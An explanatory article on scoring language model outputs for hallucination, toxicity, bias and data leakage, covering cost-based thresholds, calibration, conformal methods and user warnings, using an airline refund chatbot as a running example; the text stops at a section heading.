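# Scoring language model responses for error, toxicity, bias and data leaks, and warning users when scores are poor

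## What an output check is and what can follow from a poor score

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies use such models to answer customers, summarise documents and give advice. Some responses are false, abusive or unfair to a group of people, and some reveal information the user has no right to see. Many companies therefore run a second program, an output check, which scores each response after the model generates it and before or while the user sees it. Engineers often use the broader term "guardrail". *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in a model's inputs and outputs and determines whether and how to step in. An output check is the part of a guardrail that deals with outputs.

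### One response from start to finish

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt relied on this and booked flights. The airline's policy page, which the chatbot's answer linked to, ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. According to the decision, Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. But language models make this type of error, and this example is easy to follow through a system that has output checks.

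Suppose an airline's chatbot runs on a language model. When a customer asks about a refund, the system looks up the relevant passage of the refund policy and passes it to the model with the question. The model drafts an answer that wrongly says the customer can claim within 90 days, even after travelling. Four checks score the draft on scales where 1 is worst, giving it hypothetical scores of 0.91 for hallucination, 0.01 for toxicity, 0.02 for bias and 0.03 for data leakage. A rule then compares each score with a threshold, the score at which the system acts. If the hallucination threshold is 0.70, the draft has crossed it, and the system does whatever its designers chose for that case, such as discarding the draft and passing the customer to an employee. If all four scores had been under their thresholds, the customer would have seen the draft unchanged. For some other scores, such as a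 confidence score, which expresses how likely a response is to be correct, a low number triggers the action.

*SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, also applies four checks to finished responses, but two look for harmful content and two for error. One error check generates several versions of the answer under different random settings and treats disagreement among them as a sign of hallucination. The other runs only when the system has retrieved documents, and compares the answer with them. The framework then either releases the response or blocks it and substitutes a safe one.

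### Four flaws, four yardsticks

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or not supported by the source it was given. A statement can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarisation might count that answer as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might not, because it is true.

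The proposed remedy is to state explicitly what a response is checked against. The evaluator breaks the response into single claims, names the reference (a document, a database, the real world), and states which source takes precedence when two conflict. The evaluator then marks each claim true, false or unknown, and the response hallucinates if at least one claim is false. In one example, a news article reports that a company had revenue of $2.1 billion and missed analysts' expectations. A summary that gives the correct revenue but claims the company beat expectations hallucinates, even if the rest is accurate. Claims that nobody can evaluate stay "unknown" and do not automatically count against the response, so this rule is narrower than the older practice in summarisation research of counting any unsupported statement as a hallucination.

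For the refund chatbot, the natural reference is the policy document. A check against it catches the 90-day mistake but passes a false answer if the document is out of date.

No reference document can settle whether a text is toxic. A toxicity score is meant to estimate how likely readers are to find a text abusive, hateful or otherwise harmful, so it depends on people's judgment, which may differ even for the same sentence. Official definitions tend to go by content instead. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to the risks of generative AI from the US standards agency, lists "violent, inciting, radicalizing, or threatening content" along with hateful and stereotyping material.

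A bias score is meant to express how far a response demeans, stereotypes or disfavours a group. NIST also counts it as bias when a model performs worse for some groups or languages than for others. This is hard to see in a single response. If the chatbot explains refunds fully to customers who write standard English and curtly to those who write in a dialect, each answer may look acceptable alone, and a reviewer would have to compare answers to many customers to see the difference.

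Data leakage occurs when a response contains personal data, secrets or copied text that should not be disclosed. Whether something is a leak depends on who is allowed to see it. A chatbot can show a customer their own home address without harm, but showing it to anyone else is a leak, so a check that examines only the response's text cannot always detect one. Checking accuracy does not help either, because a true answer can be a leak. NIST notes that models can also infer sensitive facts that were never in their training data, and that even wrong inferences about a person can do harm.

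### Errors of the check

A false alarm is an acceptable response that the check flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable responses that it flags. A miss is a flawed response that the check lets through. The base rate is the share of all responses that have the kind of flaw the check looks for. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are flawed. Precision and the false alarm rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the number of false alarms. The false alarm rate compares that number with all acceptable responses, while precision compares it with the number of flawed responses the check caught. When flaws are rare, most flagged responses can be false alarms even if the false alarm rate is low.

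Better engineering can reduce these errors, but for some policies it cannot remove them. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for models that can produce any finite text, a guard can block everything forbidden and pass everything permitted if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the policy. A ban on printing 16-digit numbers meets that condition. For policies that don't, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts. The theorem does not estimate how often errors occur in practice. It also requires a precisely defined policy, and nobody has defined toxicity or bias that precisely.

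### What the system can do, and what it costs

The price of an error depends on the action attached to the score.

| Action | What the user gets | Cost when the check is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Show | The response as drafted | The user may act on a flawed answer |
| Log | The response as drafted; staff get a record | Staff spend time on good answers; even a correct flag comes too late for this user |
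| Warn | The response with a caution attached | The user discards a good answer, or learns to ignore cautions |
| Redact | The response with some words removed | Useful details disappear, such as the customer's own booking number |
| Regenerate | A new draft, after a wait | Delay and computing cost, and the new draft may be worse |
| Send to a person | An employee's answer, later | Wages and waiting time |
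| Block | A refusal or a stock message | The user loses a correct answer |

Designers can combine these. In one arrangement that Dong and colleagues describe, a failed check produces a corrective prompt, the model writes a new draft, and the check scores that draft too.

Blocking a flawed response keeps it from the user, but blocking can also withhold acceptable content, which is harder to notice. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for assistants that can see a user's shared screen, has an output guard that can block, redact or paraphrase a response before it is displayed. When the guard ran without the system's other controls, it produced the expected result in none of the test cases, because it blocked all output wherever sensitive material was involved. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) cites earlier work that found a similar problem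 with toxicity filters. Methods for removing toxicity, trained on a classifier's feedback, also suppressed benign language that was appropriate in its context.

### Finished text and streaming text

Most chatbots display a response piece by piece as the model writes it. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice this creates for a company that checks responses. If the check scores only finished responses, the company can either hold the text back until the score is ready, which makes every user wait, or show it immediately and withdraw it after a bad score, when the user may already have read it. The company can instead score the text as it streams and stop the response midway if the score is poor.

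Streaming makes checking harder because the check must judge unfinished sentences. For example, "You can claim the reduced fare" may be right or wrong depending on whether the next words are "before you travel". A check trained on complete responses hasn't been trained to do this. Li and colleagues trained one that was, using about 29,000 prompts and responses with a label on every word. It classifies each new token (a word or piece of one) and ends the response once the number of harmful tokens reaches a preset limit. A low limit means fewer misses but more false alarms, and they leave that setting to the company.

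Their check scored above 0.95 on macro F1 after reading, on average, only the first 18% of each response. Macro F1 combines precision with the share of cases found, then averages the result over harmful and harmless responses. The score is strong on the test data, but about 44% of the responses in the dataset were harmful, a far higher share than any refund chatbot is likely to produce. The word labels were also rough, because every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence counted as harmful.

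In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) train a check to forecast from the text so far how risky the rest of the response is likely to be, instead of detecting when it has already become unsafe. Both systems deal with harmful content, whereas catching a false refund rule midway through a response may often mean waiting for the end of the sentence.

### Why a warning is different

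Blocking, redacting and regenerating take effect whatever the user does. A warning leaves the flawed answer on the screen and lets the user decide what to do with it, so it works only if the user responds well.

A warning depends on the user to act, which designers of other safety systems have long treated as a weakness. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US institute for workplace safety, ranks removing a hazard, replacing it and engineering it away above training and protective equipment, because the top measures work without much human effort. NIOSH does not include warnings in its ranking, but they depend on human effort as training does. Writing about security software in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008), Cranor reported the view of warning specialists that a warning should be a last resort. She also listed the points at which a warning can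 fail. The user has to notice the message, attend to it for long enough, understand it and know what to do about it. Even a warning that succeeds at every point becomes less effective with repetition, an effect called habituation.

There is also a case for warning users instead of blocking responses. Cranor prefers automatic protection where software can identify the threat accurately, but many output checks are not that accurate. A guard on a machine seldom takes away anything the worker wanted, whereas a mistaken block takes away a good answer. A warning leaves that answer in place, and the user can check it against facts the system may not have, such as the date of the flight.

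The term "warning" covers both answer-specific warnings and standing notices. An answer-specific warning, such as a caution on an answer about refunds or a displayed confidence of 40%, varies with the response. It depends on an output check and can be no more informative than the score behind it. A standing notice, such as "this chatbot can make mistakes", is always shown. It needs no output check, but it doesn't help users tell a bad answer from a good one. Users are also more likely to become habituated to it, because they see it every time.

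### Trust, verification and reliance

To test whether a warning works, researchers have to choose what to measure, and the usual measures, trust and reliance, can differ. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. A person can distrust a system and still have to use it. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means distinguishing correct advice from wrong advice and acting accordingly. A warning that makes people reject all advice eliminates overreliance but does not produce appropriate reliance, because they also reject correct advice.

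A user who has formed an attitude toward a response can verify it, by checking it against another source, before acting on it. Moffatt could have verified the chatbot's answer by following its link, as Air Canada argued, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to double-check one part of its website against another.

Many studies measure only one of these outcomes. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 500 people either a generic disclaimer or fuller information about the risks of using language models for health questions. The fuller information lowered trust but did not make people more confident about when to rely on the model. The experiment did not measure whether they acted on wrong answers less often.

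Records of real conversations have a different gap, because they do not show which users opened another page to check a response. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, classified 368,644 replies that users sent after a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation, and found that 28.7% questioned or disputed it. But a user who types "are you sure?" is only asking the same model again. Reliance is even harder to observe in a long chat, which often has no single moment of decision. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes controlled studies that plant errors in the responses and track whether users verify them.

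The evidence has to show separately whether the score picks out flawed responses and whether telling users about it leads to better decisions, with fewer wrong answers acted on and few good ones thrown away. An accurate score has no effect if nobody reads the warning, and an inaccurate one does damage if users obey it. The effect on users may be the less studied of the two. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which drew on three workshops and 87 papers for NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reported a lack of trusted standards for monitoring AI systems in use and suggested that the monitoring of how people interact with those systems is relatively underexplored.

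## How a threshold is chosen

Designers of an output check must decide how bad a score has to be before the system acts. If the score is a reliable probability, they can calculate the threshold from the harm of flagging a good response and the harm of missing a bad one. Many raw scores are not reliable probabilities, and many designers cannot quantify these harms, so they also set thresholds in other ways, such as capping the false alarm rate.

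### The cost rule

Suppose the refund chatbot hands every flagged draft to an employee, whose time costs the airline $5 per question, and a wrong answer costs $50 if it reaches a customer. Flagging a good draft wastes $5, so the cost of a false alarm, C_false, is $5. Showing a wrong draft costs $50, while flagging it costs $5, so the cost of a miss, C_miss, is the $45 difference, nine times C_false.

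Let p be the probability that a draft is flawed. Flagging the draft has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because the flag is a mistake only if the draft is good. Showing it has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_false is less than p × C_miss, which rearranges to:

**p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)**

With costs of 5 for a false alarm and 45 for a miss, the threshold is 5/50, or 0.1. The system should flag any draft that has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, even though almost nine in ten of the drafts just above that threshold are fine, because a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card transaction although it is probably legitimate. The threshold is 0.5 when the two costs are equal, and higher when a false alarm costs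 more than a miss.

Measuring the costs from different starting points is an easy mistake to make. Elkan found it in a widely used set of German loan data, whose cost table lists a cost to the bank of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. A refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash in both cases, so the two entries should match. We would make the same mistake with the chatbot if we forgot that the airline pays the employee even when the flag is correct. C_miss would then be 50 instead of 45, and the threshold would be 0.09.

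The harm from a wrong decision also depends on the action and the response. Blocking a good answer usually does more harm than attaching a caution to it, so a system that can do both needs a higher threshold for blocking. A mistake about an $800 fare matters more than one about the size of a carry-on bag, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that the rule can account for such differences by giving each case its own threshold.

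The same arithmetic applies when a model must choose between answering and saying "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes that tests state a confidence target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's confidence in an answer is c, the expected score for giving it is c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t). This is positive only when c is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above the target. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip) and 9 points at t = 0.9. The 9-point penalty gives the same rule as in the refund chatbot example, which is to withhold any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

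Designers can apply the cost rule after training, so an airline and a hospital could use the same check with different thresholds. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) makes the general point that a calibrated predictor lets its users bring in their costs later. This works only if the predictor is calibrated. If a check is overconfident, a threshold of 0.1 no longer means a 10% chance of a flaw, and *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds then fail to guarantee error rates.

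### Rare flaws and many false alarms

The table compares two hypothetical settings of one check, assuming 10,000 responses of which 200 (2%) are flawed and 9,800 are acceptable.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flawed responses caught | 90% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Flawed responses flagged | 180 | 140 |
| Acceptable responses flagged | 490 | 49 |
| Flawed responses missed | 20 | 60 |
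| Precision | 27% | 74% |

At the low threshold, nearly three in four flags are wrong, because the 5% false alarm rate applies to 9,800 responses and the 90% catch rate applies to only 200. Raising the threshold removes 441 false alarms and adds 40 misses, which is worthwhile if a miss costs less than about 11 times as much as a false alarm (441 divided by 40). The refund chatbot, with its ratio of nine, should therefore use the high threshold. A medical chatbot might well be better off with the low one, despite its 27% precision.

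Precision also falls when the underlying model improves and nobody moves the threshold. If a new model makes a quarter as many mistakes, so that 0.5% of responses are flawed, the same check at the low threshold catches 45 flawed responses and flags about 498 acceptable ones, for a precision of 8%. Users then see almost as many warnings as before, but far fewer of them are correct.

Signal detection theory, the study of decisions made from noisy measurements, has a version of the cost rule that makes the base rate explicit. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) states it in terms of how many times as common a given score is among true cases (here, flawed responses) as among false ones. If only mistakes have costs, a system should flag a response when that ratio exceeds the number of acceptable responses per flawed one, multiplied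 by C_false/C_miss. With 2% of responses flawed and misses nine times as costly as false alarms, the ratio has to exceed 49/9, or about 5.4. With 0.5% flawed, it has to exceed about 22, because a rarer flaw requires stronger evidence.

A probability from the check needs a similar correction if the base rate in use differs from the one in the training data. Elkan proved a formula for this, which is simplest with odds, the chance that a response is flawed divided by the chance that it isn't. Suppose half the responses in the training data were flawed and the check gives a new response a score of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 2% of responses in use are flawed, the prior odds drop from 1 to 1/49, so the corrected odds are 4/49 and the corrected probability is about 7.5%. That is below the chatbot's threshold of 0.1, so the system should show the response.

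Elkan's correction assumes that only the proportion of flawed responses has changed, and that flawed responses look the same as before. This assumption may not hold for a newer language model if its remaining mistakes are subtler than the old ones.

Hallucination detectors appear to carry over the base rates of their training data. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which detectors mark the hallucinated parts of a text, a detector trained on a dataset with little hallucination predicted too little hallucination on test sets with more. On question-answering sets where hallucination was rare, a detector trained on other data predicted too much. *SHAM-Bench* recommends including enough hallucinated examples in training while preserving or explicitly modelling the mix expected in use.

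False alarms add up when a system runs several checks. If four independent checks each have a 5% false alarm rate, 81.5% (0.95⁴) of clean responses, meaning those that should pass every check, will pass all four, and the other 18.5% will get at least one flag. To hold the combined rate to 5%, each check would need a rate of about 1.3%. Real checks are unlikely to be fully independent. With a 5% rate for each check, the combined rate would stay at 5% if all four always raised false alarms on the same responses, and would reach 20% if their false alarms never overlapped. A company can measure its own combined rate by running all its checks on one set of clean responses and counting how many get any flag.

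### Calibration error and how to reduce it

Researchers usually test whether a check's scores can be read as probabilities by measuring expected calibration error. They sort responses into bins by score, find the difference in each bin between the average score and the share of responses that are flawed, and average the differences, weighting each by the number of responses in its bin. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, uses ten bins.

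A low calibration error can be misleading when flaws are rare, because an average over all responses can hide errors near the threshold, which are the ones that matter for choosing it. Suppose a check gives 9,800 responses a score of 0.01, and 1% of them are flawed. It gives another 200 responses a score of 0.5, but only 5% of those are flawed. The gaps are 0 and 0.45, so the weighted average is only 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.009. Yet the scores of the 200 responses are ten times too high. They are all above the 0.1 threshold, while the actual rate of flaws is below it, so the system would make the wrong decision under the cost rule for the whole group.

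A well-calibrated check can also be useless. If 2% of responses are flawed, a check that gives every response a score of 0.02 has no calibration error, but it cannot distinguish flawed responses from good ones.

Recalibration uses responses that people have already labelled to convert raw scores into better probabilities. Temperature scaling turns a score into the logarithm of its odds, divides by a constant T chosen to fit the labelled data, and turns the result back into a probability. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. Because T is the only adjustable number, the method cannot correct every kind of error. For example, it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged whatever the value of T, so it would not help with the 200 overrated responses above. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a step function in which a higher raw score never gets a lower probability, and it could map 0.5 to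 0.05 if the labelled data supported that.

Neither method makes the check better at ranking responses. A flawed response that scored below a clean one before recalibration can at best tie with it afterwards.

Designers can also search for the threshold directly, without relying on probabilities. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* describes trying each possible threshold on a set of labelled examples, adding up the cost of the mistakes, and keeping the threshold with the lowest total. Elkan recommended a similar method for classifiers whose scores are too extreme but whose ranking is mostly right. The search still needs the two costs and labelled examples in roughly the proportions the system will meet in use.

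### F-scores and false alarm budgets

Many benchmark studies avoid the question of costs by choosing the threshold with the best F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of flawed responses caught. It can also be written as:

F1 = 2 × true flags / (2 × true flags + false alarms + misses)

F1 weights a false alarm and a miss equally. In the example with 10,000 responses, F1 is 0.41 at the low threshold and 0.72 at the high threshold. Choosing by F1 therefore gives the high threshold whether a miss is twice as harmful as a false alarm or a hundred times as harmful, although at a hundred the low threshold clearly results in less total harm.

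F1 also depends on the share of flawed responses in the test set. A useless check that flags every response scores 0.67 when half the responses are flawed, but 0.04 when 2% are. A threshold that maximises F1 on a balanced benchmark may therefore be far too low for a chatbot that rarely gives flawed responses.

Another approach is to set a tolerable false alarm rate and catch as many flaws as possible without exceeding it. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. *Evidence of Absence* (2026), which is about warning of hidden hazards when vision fails, not language models, uses it because people ignore a warning that sounds too often. It also converts the rate to false alarms per hour, so that interface designers can choose in units users understand. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be one mistaken warning in every 200 good answers.

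A practical advantage of a false alarm budget is that setting the threshold requires only clean responses, which are plentiful. But the budget doesn't show how many flaws the check will catch, and someone who picks 1% instead of 5% is implicitly judging that fewer false alarms are worth more missed flaws.

### Conformal calibration

The simplest way to limit false warnings to 5% of clean responses is to score a sample of clean responses and set the threshold so that 5% of them exceed it. If the sample is small, the rate on new responses may be higher. Conformal calibration adjusts the threshold slightly to keep the expected rate within the target, without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed.

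The designer scores n clean responses that were not used to build the check, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and picks a target false alarm rate α. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), with the position rounded up to a whole number. The system flags a new response if its score is higher than the threshold.

With 199 clean responses and a 5% target, the position is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score. This threshold meets the target because a new clean response, if nothing distinguishes it from the other 199, is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The system flags it only if it ranks in the top ten, and the chance of that is 10/200, or 5%. Ties can only lower this rate.

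The argument holds only if the new response and the calibration responses are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them wouldn't change the probabilities. A random sample of last week's clean answers is roughly exchangeable with this week's if customers are asking the same kinds of question of the same model. Answers that engineers wrote for testing are probably not exchangeable with this week's.

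Even when the assumption holds, the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn. The rate for any particular set varies around it, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points when n is 199. Very low targets need more data. A target of 0.5% needs at least 199 responses, and a target of 0.1% needs at least 999. As with any method that limits false alarms, there is no guarantee on the rate of misses.

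In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested the method on email rather than chatbot responses. The problem has the same form, since a model scores each message and the system must decide which ones to flag. They used 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration and 7,991 emails for testing, with a target false alarm rate of 1%. They trained BERT, a small older model, to score the emails, and only prompted Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for a probability. They compared conformal calibration with an ordinary threshold tuned on a separate validation set.

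| Model | False alarm rate, tuned | Bad emails caught, tuned | False alarm rate, conformal | Bad emails caught, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Conformal calibration met the target for all three models, while the tuned threshold missed it for two. For GPT-4o, though, meeting the target severely reduced the share of bad emails caught. The model returned only ten distinct scores, so few false alarm rates were possible, and the next one below 1.5% was 0.1%. Bista and colleagues say they would reject that setup. When they averaged three runs of GPT-4o to get finer scores, it caught 73.2% of bad emails with a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

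Because the scores were coarse, recalibration also had no effect on the decisions for Claude and GPT-4o. Neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression can separate emails that have the same score. This probably matters for output checks too, since many also work by asking a language model for a number.

Bista and colleagues then calculated that if 2% of emails were bad, conformal calibration would cut BERT's false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails and raise its precision from 71% to 78%. Most of the "bad" emails in their data were ordinary spam, which may be easier to spot than phishing, so the catch rates could be too high.

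They also propose several thresholds instead of one. At most 10% of legitimate emails would go to an analyst or be treated more strictly, at most 1% would go to a specialist or be treated more strictly, and at most 0.5% would be blocked automatically. A check on model responses could similarly warn users at one score and block the response at another.

### Removing claims until the rest meet a target

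Conformal methods can also control how often the user sees a mistake, rather than how often the check raises a false alarm. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) do this by deleting doubtful parts of an answer. A language model splits the answer into claims, and a scoring method gives each claim a confidence score. The system removes every claim that scores below a threshold and joins the rest into a shorter answer.

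Suppose an answer about refunds says that a bereavement fare exists (scored 0.95), that the customer must prove the relationship (0.8), and that a refund can be claimed after travel (0.6). If only the last claim is wrong, a threshold just above 0.6 removes it and leaves a correct answer. Mohri and Hashimoto find this lowest safe threshold for each question in a labelled calibration set, sort these thresholds, and apply the same quantile rule. With 199 questions and a target of 80% correct answers, they would take the 160th smallest. If a new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, there is then at least an 80% chance that every claim left in its answer is correct.

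Mohri and Hashimoto tested this with GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of three datasets. On short biographies, where GPT-4 did badly, the share of fully correct answers rose from 25–30% to about 80%, and the system deleted about half the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the system deleted a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, a similar gain required deleting only about a tenth of them. The samples are small, and when Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split the data into halves for calibration and testing, the share of correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

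"Correct" here means correct according to whoever labelled the calibration answers. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled theirs themselves, after finding extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies.

A system can meet a demanding target by saying very little, because an empty answer contains no false claims and so counts as correct. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on models that had reference documents to draw on, and found that high targets often produced empty or uninformative answers. The paper notes that a filter can only remove information, so it cannot turn a poor answer into a good one. It recommends also reporting how many answers still contain a claim, and how many keep enough correct information to answer the question.

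Two later papers present ways to reduce the damage from deleting claims. In a chain of reasoning, a correct step may make no sense once the step before it is deleted, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calibrates how the model generates its answer, so that fewer claims need to be deleted afterwards.

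### When a threshold does not transfer

All these methods assume that new responses resemble the labelled ones. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested what happens when they don't, using a check that flags an email reply if it closely resembles text the system has retrieved. The threshold for each of two language models was high enough that the check flagged none of 192 clean calibration replies. Of 192 new clean replies from each model, it flagged 15 from one (7.8%) and 69 from the other (35.9%).

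If the new replies had been exchangeable with the old ones, a threshold above all 192 calibration scores would have flagged at most about one clean reply in 193. But Xiao had changed both the wording of the requests and the format of the source records, so their effects can't be separated. In an earlier round, where calibration and test replies shared the same request templates, the calibrated thresholds produced no false alarms. A company makes a similar change when it rewrites its chatbot's prompt or reformats its policy pages.

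A smaller shift can also make a threshold unreliable. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, the false alarm rate was 2.1% against a target of 1%, though some other pairings stayed within the target. Chen and colleagues found that the conformal factuality guarantee failed when the questions changed or when irrelevant text appeared among the reference material.

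If no event's probability differs by more than ε between the old and new distributions of clean responses, the false alarm rate is at most α + ε. This bound is hard to use because nobody knows ε in advance. The practical alternative is to recalibrate on recent clean responses after any change to the model, the prompt or the check. Bista and colleagues suggest using at least 1,000 examples.

### The value of a warning

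The cost rule assumes that a flag takes effect automatically. For a warning, the calculation also has to include how often users respond:

**Net benefit = (true flags × change in behaviour × harm avoided) − (false flags × change in behaviour × value lost)**

"Change in behaviour" is the share of warnings that change what a user does, such as phoning the airline before booking. If users react equally often to true and false flags, the warning does more good than harm when precision exceeds value lost / (value lost + harm avoided). This is another form of the cost rule.

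The threshold may affect how users react to warnings, which makes it harder to choose. In the example of 10,000 responses, suppose that acting on a wrong answer does 20 times as much harm as abandoning a good one. If 30% of warnings change behaviour at either threshold, the low threshold yields 0.3 × (180 × 20 − 490), or 933 units of benefit, and the high threshold yields 825. Now suppose that users at the low threshold notice that most warnings are wrong, and react to only 20% of them. The low threshold then yields 622 units, so the high threshold is better, even though the accuracy of the check and the harm done by each kind of mistake haven't changed.

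Users may also react differently to true and false flags. A customer who follows the link to the refund policy will abandon a wrong answer and keep a right one, so a false alarm only takes up the time spent checking. The formula leaves out responses that carry no warning. In Meyer and Kuchar's model, a person who makes the best use of an alert becomes more suspicious when it sounds and less suspicious when it does not. If chatbot users do the same, each miss is more dangerous than it would be with no warning system. The high threshold produces 60 misses, compared with 20 for the low threshold.

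Meyer and Kuchar also calculated how much an alert can add to what a person already knows. They measure the ability to tell true cases from false ones by d′, the distance between the average evidence for each, in standard deviations. A person with a d′ of 1 who gets an equally good alert can reach about 1.3 by combining the two perfectly. An alert with a d′ of 0.5 raises the same person only to about 1.08, and if they trust it too much, they do worse than they would alone. The calculation assumes that the person and the alert draw on unrelated information. It suggests that a weak output check would help an expert little and could easily do harm, while a user who can't tell whether an answer is right might gain a lot from even a modest check.

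Weather forecasters have studied how false alarms should affect the threshold. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) estimate that sending out six people for an hour costs a village $60 and losing three sheep costs it $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 10%. As many as 90% of his warnings could then be false, and the villagers would stop coming. To account for this, Roulston and Smith let the share of people who comply, q, depend on the warning threshold, w.

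In the simplest version of the model, forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and protection costs almost nothing compared with the loss. The saving from warnings is then proportional to q × (1 − w²), where w is the warning threshold and q is the compliance rate. If everyone always complied, the best threshold would be close to 0. If compliance rises in step with the threshold, so that q = w, the saving is largest when w is 1/√3, or about 58%.

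That result depends heavily on its assumptions. In one case, Roulston and Smith assumed that confident forecasts were rare, as they would be for rare flaws, and that users had little patience for false alarms. The best threshold was still high, but raising it cut the expected cost by less than 5%, because such users act only on near-certain warnings and almost no forecasts were that confident. Raising the threshold cut the expected cost most, by over 50%, when confident forecasts were common, protection was very cheap and users were only slightly put off by false alarms.

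Two inputs to these formulas, the costs and how users respond, have to come from outside the theory. Kalai and colleagues say that penalties would ideally reflect real-world harm, but call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The company that sets the threshold may also count only its own losses, not its customers'. For user response, Roulston and Smith chose their compliance curves for illustration and describe the real relationship as poorly understood. It could depend on how many false alarms users have seen recently and on what people around them are doing.

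Roulston and Smith themselves prefer that forecasters publish probabilities and let people apply their own thresholds. For a chatbot, that would mean showing a confidence score instead of a yes-or-no warning. The company would no longer have to guess how much false alarms and missed errors matter to its users, but the score would need to be well calibrated, and users would need to know what to do with a number like 85%.

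## Tests of confidence and hallucination scores

A displayed confidence of 85% can be no more reliable than the method that produced it. The five main methods for scoring how likely a response is to be correct differ in how much computation and access to the model they need. In tests, most of them rank correct answers above wrong ones more often than chance would. But no method is best for every model and task, and those that rely on the model's own uncertainty are bad at detecting mistakes the model makes every time.

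### AUROC and the risk-coverage curve

Most tests report AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". If we pick one correct answer and one wrong answer at random, AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher confidence score. A value of 1 means the correct answer always scores higher, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers score 0.6 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

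AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A model that assigns 99% confidence to all its correct answers and 95% to all its wrong ones has an AUROC of 1, even though its confidence scores are badly calibrated.

A risk-coverage curve shows what a system gains by withholding its least confident answers. Coverage is the share of answers that the system shows, and risk is the share of shown answers that are wrong. If the system shows all 100 of its answers and 20 are wrong, the risk is 20%. If it withholds the 20 answers with the lowest confidence, and 12 of those are wrong, coverage falls to 80% and risk falls to 10% (8 of 80). Repeating this at every confidence threshold traces the curve, and a better confidence score produces a lower curve.

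### Token probabilities and stated confidence

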